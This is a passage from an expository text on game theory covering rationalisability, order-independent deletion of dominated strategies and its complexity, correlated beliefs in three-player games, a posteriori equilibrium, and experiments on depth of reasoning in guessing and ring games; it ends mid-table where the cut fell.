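Because of this equivalence, there is a short proof of whether a strategy is rationalisable. To show that a₁ is rationalisable in Bernheim's game, one can list a₁, a₃, b₁ and b₃ with the belief that supports each, without carrying out the deletion. To show that a₄ is not rationalisable, one can name the mixture that dominates b₄ and note that a₂ dominates a₄ once b₄ is deleted. This second proof works even if the procedure stops early, because a deleted strategy can't be rationalisable. A strategy that remains when the procedure stops early may not be rationalisable either.

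### Why the order does not matter

In many games, strictly dominated strategies can be deleted in more than one order. One person may delete all of them in each round, another may delete them one at a time, and a third may delete as many of Ann's as possible before turning to Bob's. All three finish with the same reduced game, because each stops with exactly the rationalisable strategies of the original game, and these depend only on that game's best-reply sets.

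*On the order of eliminating dominated strategies* (Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, 1990) gives conditions under which the reduced game is unique, and strict dominance by pure strategies in finite games meets them. According to Apt's *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, Osborne and Rubinstein proved the corresponding result for dominance by mixed strategies in their 1994 textbook. The proof above works for any number of players, so Bernheim's footnote stating that the order of deletion affects the result with more than two players is wrong for strict dominance in finite games.

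Order independence can also be proved without using beliefs. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* calls a form of dominance hereditary if a dominated strategy that survives a round is still dominated afterwards. Strict dominance is hereditary by the Persistence Lemma, because some mixture of survivors still dominates the strategy. Let *R* be any game reached during the deletion, and let *R*\* be the game that results from deleting all of *R*'s dominated strategies at once. If only some of them are deleted, the rest are still dominated, so deleting them in the next round also gives *R*\*. Any two choices of which dominated strategies to delete from *R* can therefore both lead to *R*\*.

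A lemma that M. H. A. Newman proved in 1942 then implies that the final game is unique. Suppose that some game *R* could end in two different final games, one reached through *R*₁ and the other through *R*₂. Both *R*₁ and *R*₂ can also reach *R*\*, and from there some final game. That final game differs from at least one of the first two, so *R*₁ or *R*₂ can also end in two different ways. The same reasoning applies to that smaller game, then to a smaller one still, and so on without end, which is impossible because a finite game can shrink only finitely many times.

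This proof does not use the minimax theorem, and it covers several other kinds of dominance, but it does not identify which strategies survive. For example, a procedure that deletes only strategies dominated by another pure strategy also has a unique result, because this form of dominance is hereditary too. But in Bernheim's game it deletes nothing, because no pure strategy dominates b₄, and a₄ is not dominated as long as b₄ remains. All sixteen outcomes survive, although only nine are rationalisable. The proof by best-reply sets is needed to show that deletion by strict dominance, with mixtures allowed, leaves exactly the rationalisable outcomes.

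Heredity also does not ensure the right result if a strategy is deleted by mistake. In the opening game, wrongly removing Bottom leaves Middle undominated. The procedure then stops with Top, Middle, Left and Right, and the four outcomes they form do not include the only rationalisable one.

A third approach is to delete strategies that are not a best response to any belief about the opponents' remaining strategies, without referring to dominance. This makes the step from *G*′ back to *G* much shorter, because the argument doesn't need to construct any mixtures. Suppose *s* is a best response to *μ* in *G*′, and let *b* be a best response to *μ* among all the player's strategies in *G*. The round can't have deleted *b*, because *b* is a best response to *μ*. So *b* is in *G*′, where *s* does at least as well against *μ*, and *s* is therefore also a best response in *G*. Osborne and Rubinstein's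 lecture notes use the same reasoning to show that a survivor is still a best response after all the deleted strategies return.

Apt's *Order Independence and Rationalizability* compares three versions of this kind of deletion, which require the better response to come from the original game, from the game before the current round, or from the game after it. In finite games, all three give the same final game, whatever the order of deletion. This holds whether players must be certain of their opponents' choices, may have uncertain but independent beliefs, or may have correlated ones, although the final game can differ between these kinds of belief. With correlated beliefs, it is the same game that deleting strictly dominated strategies gives, by Pearce's lemma.

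### What "unchanged" means

The theorem concerns the set of outcomes that are possible under common belief in rationality. In Bernheim's game, nine outcomes are possible before the deletion of a₄ and b₄, and the same nine are possible afterwards, with the same payoffs and supported by the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't determine which of them will occur. Ann and Bob might play a₂ and b₂ in the full game, and a₁ and b₃ in the reduced one, without being irrational in either. Ruling this out requires assuming some connection between what they do in the two games. If only one outcome survives, as in the opening game, we don't need such an assumption, because common belief in rationality leads to that outcome in both.

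If the players doubt each other's rationality, removing one player's dominated strategy can affect the other player's choice. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will probably play b₂ but might foolishly play b₄. In the full game, a₄ is a best response for her if she gives b₄ a probability of at least 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The reduced game leaves out both the possibility of b₄ and the payoff of 10.

The theorem is also about pure strategies. Bernheim proved that any pure strategy used in a rationalisable mixed strategy is rationalisable, so letting players randomise adds no new pure strategies. But a mixture of rationalisable strategies need not be rationalisable. Both b₁ and b₃ survive in Bernheim's game, yet any mixture that uses both is strictly dominated in the three-by-three game, because moving an equal amount of probability from each to b₂ raises Bob's payoff in every row.

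A procedure could delete such mixtures too. Echenique and Friedenberg show that, if every round deletes everything it can, this leaves the same pure strategies and takes at most one extra round. The extra round is needed in Bernheim's game. The even mixture of b₁ and b₃ gives Bob 0 against a₄, and nothing he can play gives him more, so the mixture is not strictly dominated while a₄ remains. The second round deletes a₄, and the third deletes the mixture, although by then no more pure strategies can be deleted.

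### How long the procedure takes

Suppose *n* players have *N* strategies in total. Each player keeps at least one, so there can be at most *N* − *n* deletions. The traveller's dilemma reaches this limit. With the numbers from 180 to 300, the two players have 242 strategies between them. At every stage only the highest remaining number is strictly dominated, so each player loses 120 numbers one at a time until only 180 is left, for a total of 240 deletions.

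Before each deletion, the procedure tests at most *N* strategies, and each test requires solving one linear program, whose size is limited by the size of the payoff table. In total, the procedure solves at most about *N*² linear programs. A computer can solve a linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the whole procedure also takes polynomial time.

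Pauly uses the same loop of searching, deleting and starting again to show that elimination by pure strategies takes polynomial time. The loop gives the right answer because the order of deletion doesn't matter, so the computer never has to go back and try a different deletion. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that with weak dominance, deciding whether some order of deletion removes a given strategy is NP-complete. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel, in *The complexity of eliminating dominated strategies*, likewise classify strict dominance as simple and weak dominance as complicated.

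After one player's strategy is deleted, only the other player's strategies need testing again. Deleting one of Bob's strategies can make some of Ann's dominated, but never another of his own, because his other strategies face the same rows as before and fewer strategies are left that could dominate them. In Bernheim's game, testing every remaining strategy again after each deletion takes 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 tests. Testing only Ann's four strategies after b₄ is deleted, and only Bob's three after a₄ is deleted, takes 8 + 4 + 3 = 15.

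If only pure strategies count as dominators, no linear program is needed. Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games*, show that for two players with *n* strategies each, the whole elimination can be done in time proportional to *n*³. One way is to record, for every pair of a player's strategies, the number of opposing strategies against which the first does not give a higher payoff than the second. When this number falls to zero, the first strictly dominates the second. Setting up the counts takes about *n*³ steps. Each deletion then requires updating about *n*² counts, and there are fewer than 2*n* deletions.

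Knuth and colleagues prove that elimination by pure strategies is P-complete, which suggests that the work is inherently sequential and that using many computers at once may not help much. The traveller's dilemma illustrates why, since each number becomes dominated only after the one above it has been deleted. Pauly shows that the problem is still P-complete when the payoffs take only three values. With two values it is easier, and amounts to finding the strategies from which arrows lead into a cycle.

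In zero-sum games, P-completeness requires four payoff values. With only the values 0 and 1, if one player can delete a strategy, the other never can. For one of Ann's rows to strictly dominate another, it must give her 1 in every column. That row then gives Bob the same payoff in every column, so none of his columns can strictly dominate another.

All these running times are measured against the size of the payoff table, which may be enormous. A game with twenty players who each have two strategies has more than a million outcomes. When strategies are plans for a game that unfolds over time, the table can be exponentially larger than a description of the possible moves. Ganzfried gives a polynomial-time test for dominated actions that avoids the table in some two-player games of this kind. The test requires that players never forget what they knew or did, and it applies to a decision after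 which the player has no more choices, although the opponent may.

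## Games with three or more players

Unlike two-player games, games with three or more players raise the question of whether a player may believe that two opponents' choices are linked, even though the opponents choose separately. Suppose Carol doesn't know whether people in Ann and Bob's country drive on the left or the right. She may think each side equally likely for each of them and still be sure that both drive on the same side. Her belief is then correlated. If it were independent, the probability of any combination of their choices would be the product of the separate probabilities, so she would give a probability of only one half to their choosing the same side.

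Bernheim and Pearce originally required independent beliefs, but with three or more players, rationalisability is guaranteed to match iterated deletion only if beliefs can be correlated. A strategy is independently rationalisable if it belongs to a best-reply set in which each strategy is a best reply to some independent belief.

### An example where the two definitions disagree

Brandenburger and Dekel give a game in which Ann chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and Carol chooses A, B or C. Each cell lists Ann's payoff, then Bob's, then Carol's.

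| | A, L | A, R | B, L | B, R | C, L | C, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Carol's decision is easier to see with her own payoffs set out against the four combinations she might face:

| | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
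| **B** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A is in effect a bet that Ann will play U, and C is a bet that she will play D. B is a bet, for a smaller prize, that Ann and Bob will play either U with L or D with R.

If Carol gives each of the two matching pairs a probability of one half, she expects 0.7 from B and 0.5 from either A or C, so B is her best response. B can still be a best response when the other players' choices are imperfectly correlated. If she thinks U and D are equally likely, her expected payoff is 0.5 from either A or C, and 0.7 times the probability of a match from B. B is therefore a best response whenever that probability is at least 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

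Now suppose her belief is independent, with probability *p* that Ann plays U and probability *q* that Bob plays L. Her expected payoffs are

A: *p*

B: 0.7[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

C: 1 − *p*.

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, with weights *q* and 1 − *q*, so it can't exceed the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The expected payoff from B is therefore at most 0.7 times that larger value, while the better of A and C gives the full value, so B is not a best response to any independent belief.

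If beliefs can be correlated, no strategy is deleted and all twelve outcomes are rationalisable. U is Ann's best response if she expects L and B, and D is her best response if she expects R and B. For Bob, L is a best response if he expects U and B, and R is a best response if he expects D and B. For Carol, A is a best response to U, C is a best response to D, and B is a best response if she thinks the two matching pairs are equally likely and expects one of them to be played.

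With independent beliefs, B is eliminated first. Without B, Ann gets 1 from U and 0 from D whatever the others do, and Bob gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so D and R are eliminated next. Against U and L, Carol gets 1 from A and 0 from C, so C is eliminated too. The only remaining outcome is (U, L, A), which gives each player 1.

The two definitions disagree about B whenever Carol's payoff *v* from B for a match is at least 1/2 but less than 1, not only when it is 0.7. If *v* is below 1/2, the even mixture of A and C strictly dominates B, because it gives Carol 1/2 against every combination, so both definitions exclude B. If *v* is 1 or more, B is a best response to the certainty that Ann and Bob will play U and L. That certainty counts as an independent belief, so both definitions keep B.

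The definitions can disagree only in a game with at least three players, one of whom has at least three strategies. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, reports Pierpaolo Battigalli's observation that they agree whenever every player has only two strategies. If one of a player's two strategies does not strictly dominate the other, then the other does at least as well against some combination of the opponents' strategies, so it is a best response for a player who is certain that the opponents will play that combination.

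### What deletion finds under each definition

Requiring independence only removes possible justifications, so every independently rationalisable strategy is also rationalisable. The converse can fail, as B shows. In a two-player game, each player has only one opponent, so there are no separate choices to correlate and the two definitions coincide.

Each round of deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves the rationalisable outcomes unchanged under either definition. Deletion removes no rationalisable strategy, because a strictly dominated strategy is not a best response to any belief. The earlier proof that deletion adds none still holds when beliefs must be independent, because a belief that is independent in the reduced game is also independent in the original.

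But the procedure may stop too early. In Carol's game it deletes nothing and leaves twelve outcomes, only one of which is independently rationalisable, because the harder half of Pearce's lemma fails for independent beliefs. Under each such belief either A or C is better than B, but which one depends on the belief, and no mixture of the two is better than B under all of them. To dominate B, a mixture would need a payoff above 0.7 both against U with L and against D with R, which is impossible because its payoffs against those two pairs add up to 1.

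The minimax argument behind the lemma relies on the fact that the average of any two beliefs is also a belief. However, the average of two independent beliefs need not be independent. For example, Carol's belief is independent if she is certain of U and L, or if she is certain of D and R, but an even average of the two is the correlated belief that supports B.

One can find the independently rationalisable outcomes by using the kind of deletion that Apt studied, removing strategies that are never best responses, but allowing only independent beliefs. This test is harder than the one for strict dominance because the expected payoffs contain products of unknown probabilities, such as *pq*, which a linear program cannot handle. It makes sense to delete strictly dominated strategies first, since this removes no rationalisable outcomes, and to use the harder test only on the remaining strategies.

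### Should beliefs be independent?

Bernheim thought correlated beliefs made no sense in a game without cooperation. Two people who decide separately can't affect each other's choices, and he took those choices to be independent events by definition. If the players can communicate beforehand, he argued, the description of the game should include that communication, and the choices in this larger game are again separate. Brandenburger and Dekel say this view best suits a setting like a laboratory, where the experimenter puts the players in separate rooms before telling them what game they will play, and where the model includes every signal they could share. They think correlated beliefs are more appropriate when the players may share many signals that the model leaves out.

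Two players' choices can be statistically linked without either affecting the other, which is a problem for Bernheim's argument. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) gives the example of two players known to have attended the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may think it very likely that the two will act alike, without being able to guess how. The two have not colluded, and putting them in separate rooms would not change what the third player believes.

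Carol can arrive at a correlated belief in this way even if she thinks that Ann and Bob randomise independently. Suppose she believes that their school taught one of two approaches, each equally likely. Under one, Ann plays U with probability 0.9 and Bob independently plays L with probability 0.9. Under the other, both probabilities are 0.1. The chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in either case, so B is worth 0.574 to her, while A and C are worth only 0.5. The correlation comes entirely from her uncertainty about which approach the school taught. If she knew, her belief would be independent and B would not be a best response.

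Hammond finds it implausible, without an actual signal, for a player to think that her own choice is linked to someone else's. He also objects to relying on signals that the model omits, because it is then unclear how much correlation they make possible. But he accepts that a player may see a link between the choices of two others. Identical twins, for example, probably feel that they choose independently, while everyone around them sees them make the same choices. If Carol has to bet on whether Ann and Bob will coordinate, it would be odd to forbid her to take account of their being twins.

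Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008), in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, propose that the link can come from the players' own beliefs. In Carol's game, U is a sensible choice for Ann if she expects L and B, and L is a sensible choice for Bob if he expects U and B. D and R support each other in the same way. If Carol thinks that Ann and Bob have similar expectations, so that either both expect the first pattern or both expect the second, she has a reason to expect a match without supposing an outside signal.

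This source of correlation justifies all rationalisable strategies in games with generic payoffs, but not in every game. *A Note on Intrinsic Correlation* (Du 2009) gives a two-player game in which each player has two strategies that are best responses only to the belief that the opponent is equally likely to play either of the corresponding two. A player who chose one of them would have the same beliefs as a player who chose the other, including beliefs about beliefs at every level. Beliefs therefore could not explain why a player chose one rather than the other, so Du's procedure excludes both strategies, although deletion by strict dominance keeps them.

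Correlated beliefs can be wrong. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas, 2015) studies players who are right about each opponent individually but may be wrong about how the opponents' choices are correlated. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss their own fair coin to decide, expecting Carol to play B. Carol correctly thinks each of their strategies has probability one half, but wrongly expects them always to match. She plays B expecting 0.7 but gets 0.35 on average, when A would have given her 0.5. Her mistake is compatible with rationality, because she cannot infer from the rules or the payoffs that the coins are separate.

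Independence is therefore a further assumption about what players know, and rationality does not imply it. It is reasonable when a player who learned one opponent's choice would learn nothing new about another's. This condition is hard to satisfy when the opponents share a culture or an education. Correlated beliefs are the safer choice unless there is a particular reason to think the condition holds.

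### A posteriori equilibrium

Brandenburger and Dekel prove that rationalisability, though it lets players hold conflicting beliefs, is equivalent to a posteriori equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player receives a private signal and has a plan that assigns a strategy to every signal the player might get. Players may disagree about how likely the signals are. In an a posteriori equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal after every possible signal, given the others' plans and what the player then believes about the others' signals.

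The word "every" includes signals that a player considers impossible. Brandenburger and Dekel show why with a two-player game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

Suppose Ann will see a light that is either green or red, and Bob will not see it. Ann is certain that it will be green, while Bob thinks the colours equally likely. Ann plans to play U on green and D on red. Bob then expects 2 from L and 1.5 from R, so he plays L. Before the light comes on, neither expects to gain by changing their plan, because Ann is certain she won't see red. Yet D is strictly dominated, and Bob plays L only because he thinks Ann may play D. An a posteriori equilibrium rules out Ann's plan because D would not be optimal for her if the light turned red. The only remaining outcome is U with R, which is also the only one that survives deletion.

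Brandenburger and Dekel turn rationalisable strategies into an a posteriori equilibrium by imagining a mediator who privately recommends a rationalisable strategy to each player. For each recommendation, the player adopts a belief about what the other players have been told that makes the recommended strategy a best response. Such a belief exists because the strategy is rationalisable. For example, if the mediator recommends B to Carol, she believes that the other two have received either U and L or D and R, with equal probability. If the mediator recommends A, she believes that Ann has received U. Each player then finds it optimal to follow every recommendation.

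Conversely, each strategy that a player's plan prescribes after some signal is a best response to a belief that gives weight only to strategies that the other players' plans prescribe. These strategies therefore form a best-reply set, so all of them are rationalisable. The same equivalence holds for independent rationalisability if, after every signal, each player also regards the other players' signals as independent of one another.

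Brandenburger and Dekel conclude that common belief in rationality is enough for equilibrium behaviour of this sort. But the equivalence does not narrow down the outcomes, and because the players may disagree about the probabilities, the beliefs can be strange. Aumann gives a game in which Bob loses whatever Ann wins:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
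| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The numbers are Ann's payoffs. Top with Left is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann uses only Middle and Bottom, Bob uses only Centre and Right, and each thinks after every signal that they have a two-thirds chance of outguessing the other. Each then expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, more than the 2 that Top would give Ann or Left would give Bob. Both are following optimal plans, although they can't both be right to expect a gain.

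If the players instead agree on the probabilities of all the signals before receiving their own, the result is what Aumann calls a correlated equilibrium. In this zero-sum game, it allows only Top with Left. Carol's B survives even this stronger requirement. Suppose Ann and Bob both see the same toss of a fair coin, hidden from Carol, and play U with L on heads and D with R on tails. Carol's best response is B, and given B, neither Ann nor Bob gains by ignoring the coin. Independent rationalisability excludes this outcome, even though everyone agrees on the probabilities and nobody has a false belief.

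## What players must believe, and how many rounds experiments find

In every finite game, as in the opening one, the first round of deletion requires only rationality, and each later round requires a further order of belief in it. A player has a first-order belief in rationality if she is certain that the others are rational, a second-order belief if she is also certain that they hold the first-order belief, and so on. A strategy survives *m* rounds exactly when a rational player with *m* − 1 orders of belief in rationality could choose it, and it survives every round exactly when it is compatible with common belief in rationality.

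| Rounds survived | What the player needs | Ann's strategies | Bob's strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rationality | Top, Bottom | Left, Right |
| 2 | rationality and one order of belief | Top, Bottom | Right |
| 3 | rationality and two orders of belief | Bottom | Right |

This match holds only if each round deletes every strategy that is strictly dominated at that point. Deleting strategies one at a time leads to the same final game, but the number of steps no longer corresponds to orders of belief. With three or more players, the match also requires allowing a player to believe that opponents' choices are correlated.

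Echenique and Friedenberg credit the result to Brandenburger and Dekel and to Tan and Werlang (1988), and cite modern versions by Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) and by Friedenberg and Keisler (2021). The traveller's dilemma with numbers from 180 to 300 takes 120 rounds of deletion, so under this result, predicting that both players will name 180 requires 119 orders of belief.

### Why the rounds match the beliefs

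A rational player's strategy is a best response to some belief, so it survives the first round. If she is also certain that the others are rational, she assigns positive probability only to strategies that survive the first round, and a best response to such a belief survives the second. Each further order of belief in rationality restricts her to strategies that survive one more round.

The converse requires beliefs that support every surviving strategy. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, construct them for common belief in rationality from possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player does and believes. They take a best-reply set and create one state for each combination of strategies in it. In each state, every player knows their own strategy and holds the belief that supports it, so everyone is rational in every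 state. Players consider only these states possible, so everyone is certain that everyone is rational, certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on without end.

In matching pennies, this construction gives four states. In the state where both players show Heads, Bob wrongly expects Tails from Ann, so he believes they are in a different state. Both players are rational in that state too, so his beliefs about rationality are correct at every order. Common belief in rationality can therefore hold, and be true, even when a player wrongly predicts the other's choice.

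Belief here means certainty. In Bernheim's game, a modest doubt about Bob's rationality was enough to justify a₄. Halpern and Pass show that a player need only give positive probability to everyone being rational, to everyone being certain of this, and so on. This still requires certainty, because "everyone" includes the player herself and she knows her own beliefs. She can give positive probability to everyone being certain only if she is certain too.

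*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) derives rationalisability in two-player games without any orders of belief. It first requires that every strategy a solution concept allows be undominated in the game being played. Its second condition, called inheritance, is that strategies allowed in the full game remain allowed in the reduced game that contains them. The first condition ensures that allowed strategies survive the first round of deletion. Inheritance ensures that they are also allowed in the game that remains, so they must be undominated there too, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. Rationalisability is the largest solution concept that meets both conditions. The derivation replaces the players' beliefs about each other with an assumption about how play in one game relates to play in another, and that assumption must itself be justified.

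### When one player observes the other

Common belief in rationality leaves Bob free to expect the wrong thing from Ann. He loses some of this freedom if he knows that she can see his strategy. FayazBakhsh and Fazli (2026), in *Who Observes Whom*, study games in which some players observe others' strategies, and in which the rules, the players' rationality and who observes whom are all common knowledge. If nobody observes anyone, their solution gives the rationalisable outcomes, and if everyone observes everyone, it gives the Nash equilibria. One of their examples has these payoffs:

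| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2.5, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither player has a strictly dominated strategy, so all four outcomes are rationalisable. Bob can also justify any mixture of Left and Right by believing that Ann is equally likely to play Top or Bottom. In the only Nash equilibrium, Ann plays each row with probability 1/2 and Bob plays Left with probability 2/3.

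Now suppose Ann sees the probabilities Bob uses, but not the column he ends up with. If he played Left with probability above 2/3, she would play Top. He knows this, and against Top he would rather play Right. If he played Left with probability below 2/3, she would play Bottom, and he would rather play Left. So he must play Left with probability 2/3.

In general, the observed player's possible strategies are exactly those he uses in some Nash equilibrium. Bob knows that Ann will choose a best response to his strategy, though he may not know which one. His belief about her choice therefore amounts to a mixture of her best responses, which is itself a best response to his strategy. Since his strategy is also a best response to that mixture, the two form an equilibrium. Conversely, Bob can justify any strategy he uses in an equilibrium by expecting Ann to play her part in that equilibrium.

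Ann need not do so. In the example, Top and Bottom give her the same payoff against Bob's mixture, so she may play Top. The outcome is then not an equilibrium, because Bob would do better with Right. His expected payoff can be anything from 2/3 to 7/3, depending on what she does.

Observation also differs from commitment. If Bob could commit to Left, Ann would respond with Top and he would get 2, more than the 1.5 he gets in equilibrium. FayazBakhsh and Fazli exclude this by assuming, as in Nash equilibrium, that Bob takes Ann's strategy as given when he considers changing his own. This seems odd for a single person who knows he is being watched. It is more natural in another of their interpretations, where Bob's probabilities describe how a large population behaves, because one member's choice hardly affects what Ann sees.

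If Ann sees Bob's actual choice instead of his probabilities, the solution may rule out every choice. In matching pennies, Bob would know that Ann will match whichever side he shows, so he could not justify showing either one.

With three players, deletion may never end. In another of their games, the players form a circle and each observes only the next one. Choosing 0 gives a payoff of 0, and choosing 1 gives a payoff equal to the unobserved player's number minus twice the observed player's. Suppose all three choose 1 with positive probability. Each must then expect the unobserved player to be at least twice as likely as the observed player to choose 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the first round deletes every such combination in which someone's probability exceeds 1/2. The second round lowers the limit to 1/4, the third to 1/8, and so on without end. This does not contradict the earlier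 result for finite games, because here the procedure deletes combinations of mixed strategies, of which there are infinitely many.

### Guessing games

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) tested how many rounds of reasoning people carry out. Groups of 15 to 18 people chose numbers from 0 to 100. Only the person closest to *p* times the average won the prize of 20 German marks (about $13), which people shared if they tied. 48 people played with *p* = 1/2, 67 with *p* = 2/3 and 51 with *p* = 4/3. Each group played four times and saw all the guesses each time. When *p* is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

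High guesses in this game are only weakly dominated, though many accounts call them strictly dominated. With *p* = 2/3, the target can never exceed 66⅔, so guessing 66⅔ is never worse than guessing 80 and is sometimes better. If fifteen others all guess 75, for example, 66⅔ wins and 80 loses. But if they all guess 100, a guess of 80 wins the whole prize. No alternative could pay more, so no strategy strictly dominates 80. Nagel states that repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies leads to 0, so the rounds of deletion do not correspond to orders of belief in rationality in the way described above.

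With two players and a prize for the closest, 0 weakly dominates every other guess because the lower number is always closer to the target. People often miss this. Of the 72 subjects in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), only 16 ever chose the weakly dominant strategy, although 59 chose a best response in a nine-player contest when the experimenters specified what to believe about the other players' guesses.

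High guesses are strictly dominated if the payment depends on distance. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) uses a two-player game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and receives 0.2 × (100 − distance), where the distance is between the player's number and *p* times the opponent's. With *p* = 2/3, a guess of 67 is closer to the target than any higher guess, whatever the opponent picks. The first round therefore deletes everything above 67. The second deletes everything above 45, the third everything above 30 and the fourth everything above 20. The procedure eventually leaves only 1, and its rounds do match orders of belief in this game.

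In Nagel's first round, only 6 per cent of people chose weakly dominated numbers when *p* was 1/2, and 10 per cent when it was 2/3. But nobody in those sessions chose 0, and the average guesses were about 27 and 37 respectively. Nagel explains the guesses by a different kind of reasoning, in which a person starts from 50, as the average of random guesses or as an obvious number, and multiplies by *p* once or more. With *p* = 2/3, one step gives 33 and two steps give 22. Almost half of the guesses in the sessions with *p* below 1 were close to one or two steps, and in all sessions only 6 to 10 per cent were at three or more.

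Later researchers call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps. The sessions with *p* = 4/3 help to distinguish it from deletion. No guess is dominated in that game, so deletion gives no reason to prefer any number, yet guesses clustered near one or two steps from 50. With *p* below 1, the two kinds of reasoning can lead to similar numbers, so Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, classify the explanations that people give. Under their instructions, the remark that "playing above 66 makes no sense" counts as dominance reasoning, because it rules out numbers before forming a belief about the rest. Someone who stays below 34 because they expect an average of 50 is not reasoning by dominance.

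Guesses fell when Nagel's groups repeated the game. By the fourth round, more than half of the players with *p* = 1/2 chose numbers below 1. But the most common choice was still about two steps from the previous round's average, so the fall does not show that players had acquired more orders of belief. In 73 per cent of cases, players who had won nothing simply adjusted in the direction that would have served them better in the previous round.

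### Ring games

Guessing games leave it unclear whether a player chose a low number through many rounds of deletion or on a hunch. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, designed a game that separates the orders of rationality more clearly. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's, with the first player following the fourth. The fourth player has a strategy that strictly dominates his others.

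Each subject plays every position in two versions of the game. Only the fourth player's payoffs differ between the versions, so that player has a different dominant strategy in each. A rational person in the fourth position therefore changes her choice. In the third position, a rational person has a clear reason to change only if she is certain that the fourth player is rational. She needs a second order of belief to have such a reason in the second position, and a third order in the first. According to the instructions for *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, subjects found out nothing about other people's choices until the end, so they could not learn from experience as Nagel's subjects did.

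Kneeland found that 93 per cent of subjects were rational and 71 per cent also believed that others were. She found second-order beliefs in rationality in 44 per cent of subjects, and third-order or higher beliefs in 22 per cent. On these figures, fewer than a quarter of the subjects reasoned through four rounds of deletion.

The estimates assume that people with too few orders of belief do not react to a change in payoffs further round the ring. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction. If it fails, someone in the second position might change choice on a whim and appear to hold second-order beliefs. Lim and Xiong (2016) tested it with two identical ring games, in which subjects should choose identically if the assumption holds. Chen and colleagues report that more than three-quarters of their subjects changed at least some choices. This casts doubt on Kneeland's exact percentages,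 though one would expect a decline with each extra order.

The order of rationality that an experiment finds also depends on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that a game's structure can distort this measure, and propose a modified version of the ring game called the e-ring game. Chen and colleagues report that, in an experiment Cerigioni and colleagues reported in 2019, the correlation between people's levels in ring games and in guessing games was only 0.10. It should have been much higher if the experiments measured a fixed personal depth of reasoning.

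### Limited ability or doubt about others

A choice that survives many rounds of deletion does not prove that the player holds many orders of belief. In Chen and colleagues' guessing game with *p* = 1/2, a guess of 1 survives every round, but it is also a best response for someone who merely has a hunch that the opponent will choose 2. We can infer more from a choice that is deleted. With *p* = 2/3, someone who guesses 50 can't be both rational and certain that the opponent is rational, provided the money measures what they care about.

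Even then, we do not know why the person stopped there. She may be unable to reason further, or she may be able to but doubt that others can. Such doubt was justified in Nagel's first round. The best guess was about 25 when *p* was 2/3 and about 13.5 when it was 1/2, so someone who reasoned to 0 would have lost.

Experiments can remove doubt about the opponent by having each person play against themselves. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) in which each subject chose both numbers in a two-player guessing game and received both payoffs. Payment fell with distance from the target, so high guesses were strictly dominated, and choosing 0 twice earned the most. Yet 69 per cent chose something else. Chen and colleagues also cite Jin (2021), who used ring games in which players move in sequence and concluded that limited ability held back about half of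 the people classified at the second and third orders.

Chen and colleagues instead gave people opponents whose rationality they had no reason to doubt. They recruited 299 students in Taiwan and analysed the choices of 293. Each student played ring games and distance-paid guessing games against computers, and against choices that other students had made when facing the computers. The instructions described the computers as trying to earn as much as possible, as believing that everyone else does the same, and as believing that everyone knows this about them. A student's choices did not affect anyone else's earnings, so generosity could not affect the results.

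In the fourth position of the ring games, over 97 per cent of students chose the dominant strategy, whether they faced other students or computers. In the guessing games, 16 per cent made choices that survived at least four rounds against other students' choices, and 30 per cent did so against the computers. Doubt about others therefore explains a good part of the shortfall. But when Chen and colleagues assigned each student the lower of their levels from the two kinds of game, about 70 per cent still fell below the third order against the computers. Students who scored better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers tended to have higher levels, which also suggests that ability matters. Some students may have misunderstood or distrusted the description of the computers, so these levels do not measure ability alone.

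Chen and colleagues also conclude that controlling for doubt makes a person's level more stable across the two kinds of game, but the evidence for this is weaker. Against the computers, 38 per cent of students had the same level in both kinds of game, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the two levels were unrelated. This difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Students whose ring-game choices survived all four rounds were the most consistent, with 52 of those 74 also reaching the top level in the guessing games.

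### Choices drawn at random

A further difficulty arises if people use dominated mixtures of undominated strategies, like the even mixture of b₁ and b₃ in Bernheim's game. Echenique and Friedenberg give this game, in which Ann chooses the row and Bob the column:

| | R | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
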